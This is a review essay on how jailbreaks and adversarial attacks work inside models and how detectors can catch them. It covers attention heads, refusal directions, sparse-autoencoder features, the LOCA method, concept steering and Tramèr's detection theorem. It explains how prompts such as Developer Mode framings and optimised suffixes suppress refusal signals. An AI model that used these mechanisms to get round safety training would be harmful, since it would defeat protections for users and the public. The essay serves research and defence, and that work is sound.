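*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) examines how individual attention heads contribute to these signals. The researchers collected about 10,000 attacked requests and kept those where Llama 3 8B or Llama 2 7B refused the original request but answered the attacked version. This left 176 pairs of original and attacked requests for Llama 3 and 378 for Llama 2.

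They computed a refusal direction in a middle layer, then worked backwards to find what each earlier head adds to it. If a head multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$, its contribution to direction $r$ is

$$r^\top (W x) = (W^\top r)^\top x$$

so $W^\top r$ is the direction in the head's input that ends up as $r$ in its output. Repeating this step layer by layer gives a direction for every head. The method ignores the other components of each layer, which are not linear, so it only approximates how the signal travels.

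For each head, the team compared the distributions of its contribution on harmless, harmful and attacked requests. They measured the overlap between two distributions on a scale from 0 (nothing shared) to 1 (identical). They kept heads with an overlap below 0.5 between harmless and harmful requests, then checked which of these also changed under attack. In Llama 3, the contribution stayed roughly the same for 80 of these heads, fell for 21 and rose for 17. Most of the weakened heads were in the first four layers, while most of the strengthened ones were in layers 5 to 12.

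#### Suppressing the weakened heads by hand

To test the first group of heads, Yin and colleagues gave the models harmful requests with no attack and pushed the heads' output against the refusal signal. They later repeated the experiment on Llama 3 70B, with only 40 successful attacks to identify the heads and 50 requests to test them.

| | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
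| Weakened heads, out of those examined | 21 of 416 | 20 of 480 | 62 of 1,728 |
| Harmful answers, no intervention | about 0% | about 0% | about 6% |
| Suppressing 8 weakened heads | 95.0% | 81.6% | about 7% |
| Suppressing all weakened heads | 99.5% | 83.7% | about 98% |
| Suppressing as many random heads | 4.0% | 10.2% | – |

Suppressing a few early heads is therefore enough to make the smaller models comply, though Yin and colleagues do not claim that real attacks work only in this way. Random heads are a lenient comparison because most heads have little to do with refusal. Suppressing some of the 80 stable heads would have been a harder test. If that also produced compliance, the weakened heads would be one of several places where suppression can interrupt the signal, rather than a special weak point. Another useful test would be to restore the weakened heads during a real attack and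 see whether the model refuses again.

#### What the strengthened heads respond to

Yin and colleagues consider the strengthened heads an important source of a harmfulness signal that survives attacks. When they suppressed these heads during attacks, average activity along the refusal-related directions in the middle layers fell by 18% in Llama 2 and 14% in Llama 3. But the attacks had already reduced this activity by more, from 0.397 to 0.222 in Llama 2 and from 0.0086 to 0.0062 in Llama 3. These heads therefore supply only a modest part of the weakened signal that remains.

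The team also divided each head's contribution among the tokens of the prompt. A token's share depends on the head's attention to it and on how strongly the token's content points along the head's refusal-related direction. The words of the original request contributed about equally to both groups of heads. The difference between the groups came from the words the attack added, whose median contribution was about −1.5 standard deviations in the weakened heads and +1.5 in the strengthened ones.

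Some of this split follows from how the researchers sorted the heads. The harmful request is the same in both versions of a prompt, so a head whose contribution falls under attack must be either responding to the added words or attending less to the original ones. The figures also show that the added words themselves push the weakened heads below their normal level, beyond any effect of drawing attention away from the request.

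They also cast some doubt on what the strengthened heads detect. If these heads respond mainly to the attack's wording, they may track whether a prompt looks like a jailbreak more than whether the request is harmful. Putting harmless requests into the same templates would test this. If the heads stayed just as active, they would be responding to the template. The 80 stable heads are better candidates for tracking the harm itself.

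#### Reading the surviving signal

Yin and colleagues built a detector from these activations without training a new model. It selects parts of the network whose activations differ between harmful and harmless requests, averages the strongest activations, and flags a prompt if the average exceeds a threshold. The detector uses a wider set of parts than the strengthened heads.

The Llama 3 8B version of the detector had an average F1 score of 0.888 across ten datasets, where 1 is perfect and both missed attacks and false alarms lower the score. WildGuard, a model trained specifically to identify harmful prompts, scored 0.880. The Llama 2 7B version of the detector scored only 0.752. On a set of attacks where Gemma 2B's own refusals scored 0.270, the detector scored 0.976, so the activations contained information about the attack that did not show in the model's behaviour.

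The detector passed only 41.8% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. That was better than Llama 3 itself, which let through 32.9%, but a chatbot that blocked more than half of such questions would frustrate many users.

### From odd tokens to a signal with a name

For some jailbreaks, people can name both the change to the prompt and the behaviour it affects. *ASGuard* (2025) examines one such case, in which changing the grammatical tense of a request makes a model answer it instead of refusing. It identifies attention heads that are active in these attacks and adjusts them to make the model refuse. It remains unclear why tense should matter to those heads, but a plausible explanation is that safety training contained few harmful requests in that form.

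For optimised suffixes, only the later steps of the mechanism have been described so far in terms people understand. In Qwen 1.8B, attention moved from the request to the suffix and the refusal signal fell, but this doesn't show what in the suffix tokens drew the attention. The tokens might share a property that people could learn to recognise. They might instead match what each attention head responds to in many small, unrelated ways that add up, like the small changes to 400 overlapping features. In that case, no single concept would describe why the suffix works.

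The vulnerability may also come from how few components pass on the concept of harm, more than from the concept itself. Arai, Shibahara and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Defense in LLM via Attention Head Analysis and Selective Intervention*, also identify attention heads that influence whether an answer is safe, by comparing harmful prompts before and after a successful attack. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) reports that training a model to spread its safety behaviour across more heads made it considerably more resistant to several common jailbreaks while keeping it useful. If the vulnerability does come from relying on so few components, an attack can depend on a recognisable concept and still exploit a flaw in how one model was trained.

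## How much of a jailbreak named concepts can explain

When Yu and colleagues reset a single signal, nearly all the attacks they tried stopped working. If one named concept explains jailbreaks in general, it should predict which attacks succeed, even when they use an unfamiliar method, and explain why a particular prompt worked.

### Predicting success on an unfamiliar attack

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) applied 35 jailbreak methods to 300 harmful requests and tested the resulting prompts on five open chat models. The dataset's 10,800 attempts presumably include the plain requests. Success varied widely between methods. On Ministral 8B, the median method worked 26% of the time, and the best, a persona prompt, worked more than 90% of the time.

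The team trained probes to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed from the activations at the last token of the prompt, averaged over all layers. The probes were linear models, small neural networks and small transformers. Half the examples were successes, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the training data included every jailbreak method, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three models and at least 70% for the other two.

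Kirch and colleagues then left each of the ten most successful methods out of the probes' training in turn. Accuracy on the missing method typically averaged below 70% and was often worse than guessing. The exception was Ministral, which had no dedicated safety training. They conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt, but add that a universal feature could exist in a form their probes cannot find.

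The probes may also have learned to recognise the methods. If a persona prompt works 90% of the time and swapping letters for digits works 2% of the time, a probe can predict success well just by telling the two apart. Balancing successes and failures across the whole dataset does not remove this cue, and the cue doesn't help with a method the probe has never seen. Poor transfer to new methods therefore doesn't rule out a shared mechanism. A more direct test would compute the refusal direction from plain requests and check whether activation along it separates successes from failures within each method.

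Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to change the models' behaviour. They added a fixed multiple of a linear probe's weights to the activations. With the neural network probe, they instead adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe's output reached a target. This second method controlled the models better. It nearly doubled the success of harmful requests when used to increase it, and produced the largest reduction when used to decrease it. They infer that models encode the relevant features non-linearly, in which case no single direction could capture them. But the second method also tailors the change to each prompt, which could explain some of its advantage.

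### Features for harm and features for refusal

A single direction could also contain several concepts. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tried to separate them in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. In each layer, they took the ten autoencoder features whose directions were closest to the refusal direction, then kept the 20 features overall with the largest estimated effect on the first word of the answer. They repeated this for seven kinds of harmful request. They labelled the features that appeared for every kind "refusal" features and the rest "harm" features.

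Suppressing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing 100 times as many randomly chosen features reduced it by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. Harm features therefore seem to help activate refusal features, as we would expect if a model detects harm before it refuses.

The team next examined harmful requests reworded to sound innocent. They had GPT-4o make the harm explicit again. The table shows how much lower the features' activity was in the innocent-sounding version than in the explicit one.

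| | Refusal features, Gemma | Harm features, Gemma | Refusal features, Llama | Harm features, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 73% | 49% | 40% | 10% |
| Attack failed | 18% | 30% | 10% | 5% |

Refusal features weakened much more when the attack worked. They also weakened when the team appended readable suffixes, and in one example most of the drop came with the word "fictional". *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where all of the top 25 features its method selected weakened under jailbreaks.

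This is good evidence that weakened refusal features accompany successful attacks, but not that they fully explain those attacks. Yeo and colleagues considered only features close to the refusal direction, so their search would have missed an attack that worked through anything else. They acknowledge that the search depends on how good that direction is. The labels are also based on how many kinds of request share a feature rather than on what it means, so a feature for "illegal" might appear for all seven kinds and be labeled as refusal.

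### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, gave up on a single explanation for all attacks. Their method, LOCA, starts from a harmful request that a model refused and a jailbreak version that it answered. It then looks for the fewest changes to the jailbreak's activations that bring the refusal back:

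1. Match each token of the jailbreak to a token of the refused request. A jailbreak is usually much longer, so LOCA repeats the request's tokens until the lengths agree. The tokens of the chat format are the same in both prompts and match one to one.
2. For every token and every feature in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, estimate how much copying that feature's value from the refused request would help.
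3. Make the most helpful change and leave everything else alone.
4. Recalculate the estimates, because the first change may alter the effect of the next, and repeat.

The estimate for token $i$ and feature direction $v$ is

$$d(i,v) = \Big[\nabla_{h_i} \mathrm{KL}(p_o \,\|\, p_j)^\top v\Big]\;\Big[(h^o_i - h_i)^\top v\Big]$$

Here $h_i$ stands for the jailbreak's activations at that token, and $h^o_i$ for the matching activations from the refused request. $\mathrm{KL}(p_o\|p_j)$ measures how much the model's predictions for the first word of its answer differ between the two prompts, and is zero when they agree. The first bracket is the rate at which this difference changes as the feature grows stronger, and the second is how far the feature has to move. If the rate is −0.4 and the feature has to rise by 1.5, LOCA predicts the difference will fall by 0.6. Across 28,000 changes to Llama's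 activations, the predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the actual effects.

| Model | Average number of changes | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6–8 | early |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9 | 36 onwards |
| Qwen 3 8B | 10 | 22 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12 | 10 |

The figure of about six changes is for Llama. Two earlier methods, one of them from Yeo and colleagues, often failed to restore refusal after 20 changes. Both average their estimates over all tokens and choose the whole list of changes at once. LOCA also performed worse when Kumar and Ahuja removed its token-by-token estimates and its recalculation. The comparison is a little unfair to the older methods because they were designed to steer every token, and Kumar and Ahuja had to adapt them.

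"Restoring refusal" here means that the answer starts with the same token as the original refusal. This measure can count an answer as a refusal even when the model complies. Given a jailbreak with instructions to act in "Developer Mode", the model began with "I cannot fulfill your request" and then complied. In about 10% of Llama's successful jailbreaks, the answer began with the same word as the refusal. Kumar and Ahuja also had a separate model judge complete answers for 50 Llama jailbreaks, and LOCA again did best, but only after all 20 changes. Six changes may therefore be too few to stop some of these jailbreaks.

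#### A request for illegal firearms

Kumar and Ahuja work through one example, a Developer Mode prompt that got Llama to explain how to acquire firearms illegally. They ran LOCA separately on a middle layer and an early one. The last column shows the difference in predictions remaining after each change.

| Layer | Token | Change in feature | What usually activates the feature | Difference left |
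|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | "assistant", in the chat format | +1.50 | Harmful requests | 0.77 |
| 11 | Closing punctuation | −1.48 | Requests to write code | 0.04 |
| 3 | "fabric", from "fabricating" | −0.79 | Generic text, no clear pattern | 4.03 |
| 3 | "assistant", in the chat format | −0.39 | Newsletters, cookies and log-ins | 2.71 |
| 3 | Closing punctuation | −0.87 | Full stops in text about chemical companies | 0.99 |
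| 3 | A full stop | −1.20 | Full stops in text about chemical companies | 0.77 |
| 3 | The marker that ends the user's turn | +0.70 | Mostly harmless questions | 0.40 |

The two changes in layer 11 are easy to interpret. The jailbreak weakened a signal for harmful requests and made the prompt look like a request for code. The second change fits the jailbreak's name, "Developer Mode".

The early layer is much harder to interpret. The jailbreak tells the model to fabricate answers when it lacks knowledge, and Kumar and Ahuja suggest that lowering the first feature undoes a belief that fabricating website addresses is harmless. The feature's description doesn't support this, since the feature responds to generic text with no clear pattern. The last change strengthened a feature for harmless questions, yet it made the model refuse. Kumar and Ahuja suspect they misinterpreted that feature, and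 they describe interpreting the early layers as slow and error-prone.

The readable part of the explanation therefore begins partway through the network. By layer 11, Llama has combined the words of the prompt into something like "harmful request" or "request for code". It does this in the earlier layers, where the named features are least helpful for explaining how.

#### Restoring refusal without undoing the attack

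LOCA worked about as well when Kumar and Ahuja matched the jailbreak's words to random words of the original request. They suggest that most words in a refused request carry similar safety information, so copying from any of them helps. If so, a change at the token "fabric" may only add a signal to refuse at a place where the model is sensitive to it, rather than repair what the jailbreak did there.

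A change can also work through a route that the model does not normally use, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) shows with a network of three units. For example, suppose the first unit copies the input but does not affect the output, the second is always zero, and the third copies the input. The output is twice the second unit plus the third. An input of 1 gives units (1, 0, 1) and output 1, and an input of 5 gives units (5, 0, 5) and output 5.

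If we now run the network on 1 and copy in the value along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ from the run on 5, the units become (3, 2, 1) and the output is $2\times2+1=5$. The output changed only because the copying activated the second unit, which is otherwise always zero, even though the experiment seems to have found where the network stores its input. One way to check for this illusion is to remove the part of the direction that has no effect on the output, here the first unit, and copy again. The second unit is zero in both runs, so the output would stay at 1.

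LOCA copies values along directions that mix thousands of numbers, so some of its changes could work this way. Running the experiment in reverse would also help. Researchers could start with the plain request that the model refused, copy in the jailbreak's values for the same few features, and see whether the model complies. If it did, those features would be enough to produce the jailbreak as well as to stop it.

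### A list of 1,036 concepts

Optimised suffixes are harder to explain with named concepts, because the prompt itself offers few clues. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, studied them using 1,036 pairs of opposing concepts chosen in advance, such as genuinely pursuing a goal versus exploiting the reward system. They wrote a short description of each side of a pair, and language models then wrote 1,000 stories for each side, in five languages and ten genres. To get a direction for each pair, they subtracted the average activations of one set of stories from those of the other.

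The names fit ordinary text reasonably well. For every pair, the team found at least one passage from real chats or web pages that scored high along the direction and that another language model judged to express the concept.

The team then generated suffixes for 620 harmful requests on each of three models. At the last token before the answer, they compared the average activations with and without the suffix and ranked the concepts by how far the cosine similarity moved. These were among the largest shifts on AdvBench, the larger of their two sets of requests:

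| Model | The suffix moved the activations towards |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Complying with hypothetical framing; fulfilling harmful requests written in cipher; helping with bioweapons |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gaming a preference model; pursuing a proxy goal; considering only the people in the conversation; exclusive design |
| Gemma 2 9B | Disclosing secrets in role-play; helping with bioweapons; treating all guidelines as flexible |

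Scherbakov and colleagues conclude that the method finds interpretable structure in prompts that look meaningless. The cipher result is the most suggestive, because gibberish looks a bit like a coded message. But the same suffixes moved Qwen almost as far towards helping with bioweapons, although most of the requests weren't about bioweapons. The connection between exclusive design and an attack on Llama is even less clear.

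The concepts may rank highly because they share something more general, such as complying instead of refusing. The directions overlap a great deal. For example, "warmth versus coldness" has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with "empathy versus indifference". Qwen's list contains only about ten effective directions, by a measure that would give 1,036 if all the directions were perpendicular. Nearby concepts differ by more than measurement noise, so they are not duplicates, but ten names at the top of the ranking may still amount to only one or two independent findings. Scherbakov and colleagues warn that a high reading can come from a correlated direction.

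#### Steering against the suffix

To test whether the shifts matter, the team took the five concepts that had moved most at one layer and pushed the activations back, one concept at a time. They changed only the last token before the answer:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,v$$

Here $v$ is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1, so $\alpha = 0.5$ adds a vector half as long as the activations. A separate model scored the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 1. The table gives averages for AdvBench, including a control with three random directions per model.

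| | Suffix, no steering | Concepts, $\alpha=0.5$ | Random directions, $\alpha=0.5$ | Random directions, $\alpha=-0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.527 | 0.079 | 0.377 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.340 | 0.201 | 0.332 | 0.263 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.101 | 0.091 | 0.103 | 0.107 |

On Qwen, a random push to the activations reduced harmfulness by 0.150, about a third of the 0.448 reduction from using the concepts. Part of that reduction therefore comes simply from disturbing the activations. An optimised suffix may depend on precise activations that almost any large change disrupts, or the disturbance may make the answers less useful.

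On Llama, adding the random directions at $\alpha=0.5$ had almost no effect, but subtracting them lowered the score to 0.263. A random direction has no meaningful sign, so adding and subtracting it should have the same effect on average. Averaged over both signs, random directions account for about 31% of the concepts' effect on each of these two models, though this estimate is rough because it uses only three directions per model. Most of the effect still depends on choosing the right directions. In Gemma, the suffixes rarely worked to begin with, so there was little to reduce.

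The random-direction control does not test whether the concepts' names are right. In Llama's 4,096-dimensional activation space, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the refusal direction, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.016. The concept directions probably contain much more of the refusal direction, since many of them come from stories in which one character refuses and another complies. A stricter control would remove the refusal direction from each concept and steer again, or steer with concepts from the list that the suffix barely affected.

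One result suggests that the concepts are not just different labels for refusal. The same steering made the models refuse at most 0.6% of harmless requests, whereas when Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction, models refused even questions about yoga. But Scherbakov and colleagues changed a single token, which may be too small a change to make models refuse harmless requests.

Steering a model along a named direction can also affect refusal when the name has no obvious connection to refusal. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards "Self-Awareness" raised the success rate of harmful requests from 4% to 42%. This does not show that ordinary jailbreaks work by making a model self-aware.

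#### What a fixed list leaves out

A ranking of named concepts always has a top entry, even if the attack works through something not on the list. Scherbakov and colleagues chose concepts relevant to AI safety, so their method could describe the suffixes only in those terms. If a suffix worked partly by resembling a fragment of a web page, for example, the ranking could show this only through whichever safety concept overlapped with it.

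It would help to measure how much of the change in activations the list of named concepts accounts for. The share of the change that lies along one direction is the square of the cosine similarity between the change and that direction. Yu and colleagues found similarities of up to about 0.6 in Llama and Mistral, so the refusal direction accounted for at most about 36% of the change. A long list would account for more, but some of that would be by chance. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, 1,036 independent directions can reproduce about a quarter of a random change.

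Resetting this minority of the change was still enough to stop nearly all the attacks, so its size understates its importance. A good test of whether named concepts fully explain an attack would therefore copy only the named part of the attack's change into a refused request, then only the unnamed part, and compare how often the model complies.

### How far to trust a dictionary

Sparse autoencoders don't rely on a fixed list of concepts, but the features they produce may not be the ones the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. The autoencoders explained 71% of the variation in the activations, which would normally count as a fairly good result. Yet three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best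 recovered 43%. Almost all the features they found were among the most common.

A dictionary's training data matters for jailbreaks because harmful requests are rare in ordinary text, so a dictionary trained on web pages may have no good features for them. Kumar and Ahuja found Llama's features much easier to interpret than Gemma 2's, and attributed this to the training data of Llama's dictionary, which included chats and examples of misaligned behaviour.

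Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B in which each feature's direction had to stay close to a random starting point. These did almost as well as ordinary autoencoders on the usual tests:

| Test | Ordinary | Nearly random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Reading a concept from a single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts by changing features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

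The interpretability score measures how well a language model can use a short description of a feature to predict when the feature is active. A convincing description is therefore weak evidence that the feature is a natural unit of the model's computation. The "nearly random" directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which still leaves considerable room for learning. With completely fixed directions, the score for editing facts fell to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

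#### Two conflicting probe comparisons

Two studies reached opposite conclusions about whether dictionary features give a clearer reading of jailbreaks than raw activations. Yeo and colleagues trained one probe on the activations and another on their few refusal features, using plainly worded harmful and harmless requests. They tested both probes on harmful requests, some plainly worded and some reworded into successful jailbreaks.

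| | Plain harmful requests | Successful jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, raw activations | 85% | 52% |
| Gemma, refusal features | 88% | 85% |
| Llama, raw activations | 97% | 3% |
| Llama, refusal features | 83% | 66% |

The refusal features look far better, but the scoring counts a successful jailbreak as correct only if the probe labels it "harmless", because Yeo and colleagues wanted to know whether the probe could predict that the model would comply. On Llama, the probe on raw activations labelled 97% of the jailbreaks harmful. The requests were harmful, but these labels counted as errors. This fits the finding that harmfulness and refusal are separate signals, but it isn't strong evidence, because the test contained no harmless requests and a probe that labelled everything harmful would have given about the same result.

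In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested ways to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. They labelled harmful requests as harmful even when the jailbreak worked, and they included harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a request for synonyms of words in a harmful text. A linear probe detected harmful requests almost perfectly, even in jailbreaks missing from its training data. No single dictionary feature could fit the training examples. A combination of about 20 could, but it did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks.

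Adapting the dictionary to chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction than on the original activations, so the reconstruction had lost information about harmful intent. The dictionary did help the team notice accidental formatting differences between their harmful and harmless examples, but Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could also do this kind of work.

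Smith and colleagues offer two explanations for the missing feature. The model may represent harmful intent as a single concept that the autoencoder failed to learn, or it may have no such concept, and the linear probe may combine many smaller signals to predict what people call harmful. In the second case, "harmful request" would be a useful name for the probe's output but not for any single thing inside the model. An attack could then change only some of those signals.

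## Detecting attacks from a model's internal features

A detector can catch an attack without explaining how it works. Its builders judge it by the share of attacks it catches and the share of harmless inputs it flags by mistake. But the four accounts of adversarial inputs differ on what traces an attack leaves in the activations, so each implies a different target for detection, and under one of them there may be no trace to detect.

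### What each account predicts

If attacks reverse non-robust features, an attacked input can look just like an ordinary member of the wrong class. This happens in the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues, where each input has one strongly predictive number and 400 weakly predictive ones. If an attacker shifts all the weak numbers of a class +1 input by 0.4 and leaves the strong one alone, the result has the same distribution as natural class −1 inputs whose strong number is wrong. These make up 5% of class −1, so a detector that handles 99% of ordinary inputs correctly can reject or mislabel at most a fifth of them. It must therefore accept at least four fifths of the attacked inputs and give them the wrong label, so the option to reject inputs doesn't help the defender here.

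Attacks may be easier to detect in photographs. A dog still looks like a dog after an attack, and natural photographs in which the visible evidence points to "dog" and the faint evidence points to "plane" may be much rarer than 5%. A detector could look for that conflict, but it would need a way to measure the two kinds of evidence separately.

If an attack exploits a flaw of one trained model, the model's answer should be fragile. A detector could crop the image slightly, or run a separately trained copy of the network, and flag the image if the answer changes. Yin and colleagues describe SmoothLLM, a defence for language models that similarly perturbs the prompt at random several times and combines the outputs. But fragility doesn't prove that the attack exploits such a flaw. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes leaves the image near a class boundary, where a small change may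 undo the attack whatever features it used.

If an attack works through interference, it should change many features slightly in the same direction. In the earlier example, the attacker raises 400 features by 0.025 each. If features ordinarily vary by about that much, no single rise looks unusual. But the total rises by 10, while independent variation typically changes it by only $\sqrt{400} \times 0.025 = 0.5$. A detector that counts active features or adds up their activations could therefore catch an attack that would be missed by checking each feature separately. If half the overlaps are negative, however, the rises and falls cancel, and the total may hardly change.

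Attacks should be easiest to detect if the concept account is right. If a jailbreak suppresses refusal but leaves the model's internal harmfulness signal readable, a detector can use that signal whether or not the model is about to refuse.

| Account | What a detector could look for | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Non-robust features | Perhaps nothing, since the activations resemble real evidence for the wrong class | New networks learn real classes from the perturbations; 95.1% of standard attacks at 16/255 keep the target label after small changes to the image |
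| Bugs | An answer that changes when the image changes slightly | 85.7% of Nakkiran's images revert to the correct label, but only 4.5% of standard ones do |
| Interference | Unusually many active features | PGD raised the count in a ResNet-18's last block from 126 to 351, but a one-step attack raised it only to 128 |
| Suppressed refusal | A harmfulness signal in a prompt that the model is about to answer | The detector of Yin and colleagues worked on attacks that Gemma 2B failed to refuse; in Llama 3.1 8B, rewording and code lowered the harmfulness signal too |

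The evidence doesn't fully support any row. The two image rows in the middle describe detectable attacks, but for each, a common attack leaves little of the predicted trace.

Training a probe finds whatever combination of activations separates attacks from harmless inputs. In experiments at Google DeepMind, a linear probe detected harmful requests almost perfectly where no single dictionary feature could. Nobody has to name what the probe detects, so its success is little evidence about whether attacks work through meaningful concepts or through features no human would name.

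### Two detectors for images

Li, Tan and colleagues, in *Interpretable Adversarial Example Detection via High-Level Concept Activation Vector*, tried to detect attacks by their effect on concepts. They cut clean ImageNet photographs of a class into patches and grouped the patches that produced similar activations. For minibuses, one group showed wheels, and for stone walls, one showed masonry. For each group they trained a linear classifier to separate its activations from those of random images, which gave a direction $v_C$ for that concept. They then measured how strongly the concept affected the network's answer on a single image:

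$$S_{C,k}(x) = \nabla h_k\big(f(x)\big) \cdot v_C$$

Here $f(x)$ denotes the activations in a middle layer and $h_k$ is the score for the predicted class $k$. If $S_{C,k}$ is large and positive, strengthening the concept would raise that score. A second linear classifier uses these sensitivities for all of a class's concepts to label the image as clean or attacked. The most influential patches showed the banana in clean pictures of bananas and the background in attacked ones.

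The team tested the detector on 100 ImageNet classes with eight attacks, including PGD and a one-step attack, using equal numbers of clean and attacked images. Its average accuracy was 97.9% for GoogLeNet, 95.6% for Inception-v3 and 98.0% for ResNet-34. It caught 96.1% of the attacks on ResNet-34, which together with the 98.0% accuracy implies a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%.

These figures may largely reflect how the test was set up. The procedure appears to sort attacked images by their original class, so the "banana" detector compares clean bananas with attacked bananas. It measures how banana patches affect the score for "banana" in the clean images, but the score for some other class in the attacked ones. The measurements would probably differ even if the attack had not changed any concept, because they concern different scores. Also, in practice nobody knows the original class of a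 suspicious image. A fairer test would choose the concepts based on the label the network gives, and compare attacked images with clean images that get the same label.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureLens*, looked for attacks in the image's pixels rather than in the network's internal features. They computed 51 statistics from the pixels. Of these, 39 describe how brightness changes from pixel to pixel, nine describe how the image divides into coarse and fine detail, and the rest measure edges, texture and distance from a reference set of normal images. A small classifier then used the statistics to decide whether the image was adversarial.

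When the classifiers were trained and tested on images from the same kind of attack, accuracy was between 97.8% and 99.85%. In a harder test, they were trained on one of four kinds of attack and tested on another. Accuracy was between 86.2% and 99.6%, and the best of the three classifiers averaged about 95%. Accuracy was lowest when the training images came from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for very small perturbations, and the test images came from DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial images.

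*FeatureLens* also detected images that attackers add to a harmful prompt to jailbreak a model that accepts pictures. Its accuracy was 86.8% when attackers could change each pixel value by up to 16/255 and 98.2% when they could change it by any amount, though each of those test sets contained only about 200 images.

So a detector can do well by detecting unusual fine detail in a picture, without using features such as wings or fur. It might even be relying on differences in how the experimenters produced and saved the attacked and clean files. Neither detector's accuracy is strong evidence of how the attacks work.

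### A robust detector implies a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that noticing that an image is suspicious is not much easier than saying what it really shows. The proof concerns classifiers that may reject an image instead of labeling it. Such a classifier is robust on a clean image $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every image within $\epsilon$ of $x$.

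Anyone who has such a detector can build an ordinary classifier, one that never rejects, that is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$. Given a possibly attacked image $\hat x$, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on $\hat x$. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects $\hat x$, search all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and output that image's label.

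Suppose the attacker has moved a clean image $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$. The search in step 2 can't come up empty, because $x$ itself is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and the detector accepts it. The search may instead find some other accepted image $x'$, but

$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat x) + d(\hat x, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

and the detector gives the correct label to every image it accepts within $\epsilon$ of $x$. The output is therefore right either way. The argument resembles a standard result about error-correcting codes: a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

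The search makes this classifier too slow to run. With a limit of 4/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine settings, which gives up to about $10^{2931}$ images to check. Tramèr uses the construction to test whether a new detector's reported success is plausible. If that success implies a classifier far more robust than any researchers have trained, the report is probably wrong.

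He applied the test to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them failed it. One had a reported accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of size 2.9, counting rejected attacks as correct. That implies a slow classifier with 75% accuracy at size 1.45, where the best classifier at the time reached 30%. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks, made without regard to the detector, and researchers later broke several of these detectors with stronger attacks.

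The same arithmetic is a useful check on the concept-vector detector. Its ResNet-34 misclassifies 26.7% of clean ImageNet photographs, and the detector misses 3.9% of attacks and flags about 0.1% of clean images. Together, these errors leave at least 69% accuracy. If the error rates held for every perturbation of size 1.0, the limit for its PGD attack, a slow classifier with 69% accuracy at size 0.5 would have to exist. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 54%. More likely, the detector recognises the eight attacks it was trained on and would miss others.

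A proof in the other direction shows how to turn a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ into a detector that is robust at $\epsilon$. The detector rejects an image if any image within $\epsilon/2$ of it gets a different label. To fool it, an attacker would need an image $\hat x$ for which every image within $\epsilon/2$ gets the same wrong label. But some image lies halfway between $\hat x$ and the clean $x$, within $\epsilon/2$ of both, and the robust classifier labels it correctly. Even without an attack, the detector rejects clean images that the classifier labels correctly but not robustly. A classifier with 79% robust accuracy would give a detector that fails on up to 21% of clean images.

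The proofs leave open whether slow classifiers might be easier to make robust than fast ones, which would make a very good detector less surprising. Tramèr doubts it, because the bottleneck seems to be data. Adversarial training reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, and its failures come on new images. When he compared mathematically guaranteed accuracy instead of experimental results, he found that one detector's 37% at 8/255 was close to the best classifier's 39% at 4/255.

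The theorem covers any detector, including one that reads activations, since activations are computed from the image. It therefore applies even if we know which of the four accounts is true. But the theorem requires a suitable measure of distance between inputs. Stickers placed on part of a scene don't fit, because the usual measure of their size doesn't satisfy the inequality in the proof. Many jailbreaks don't fit either. One could count changed tokens for a short optimised suffix, but a request rewritten as a role-play scene has no natural limit on how much it can differ from the original.

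### Testing for two concepts at once

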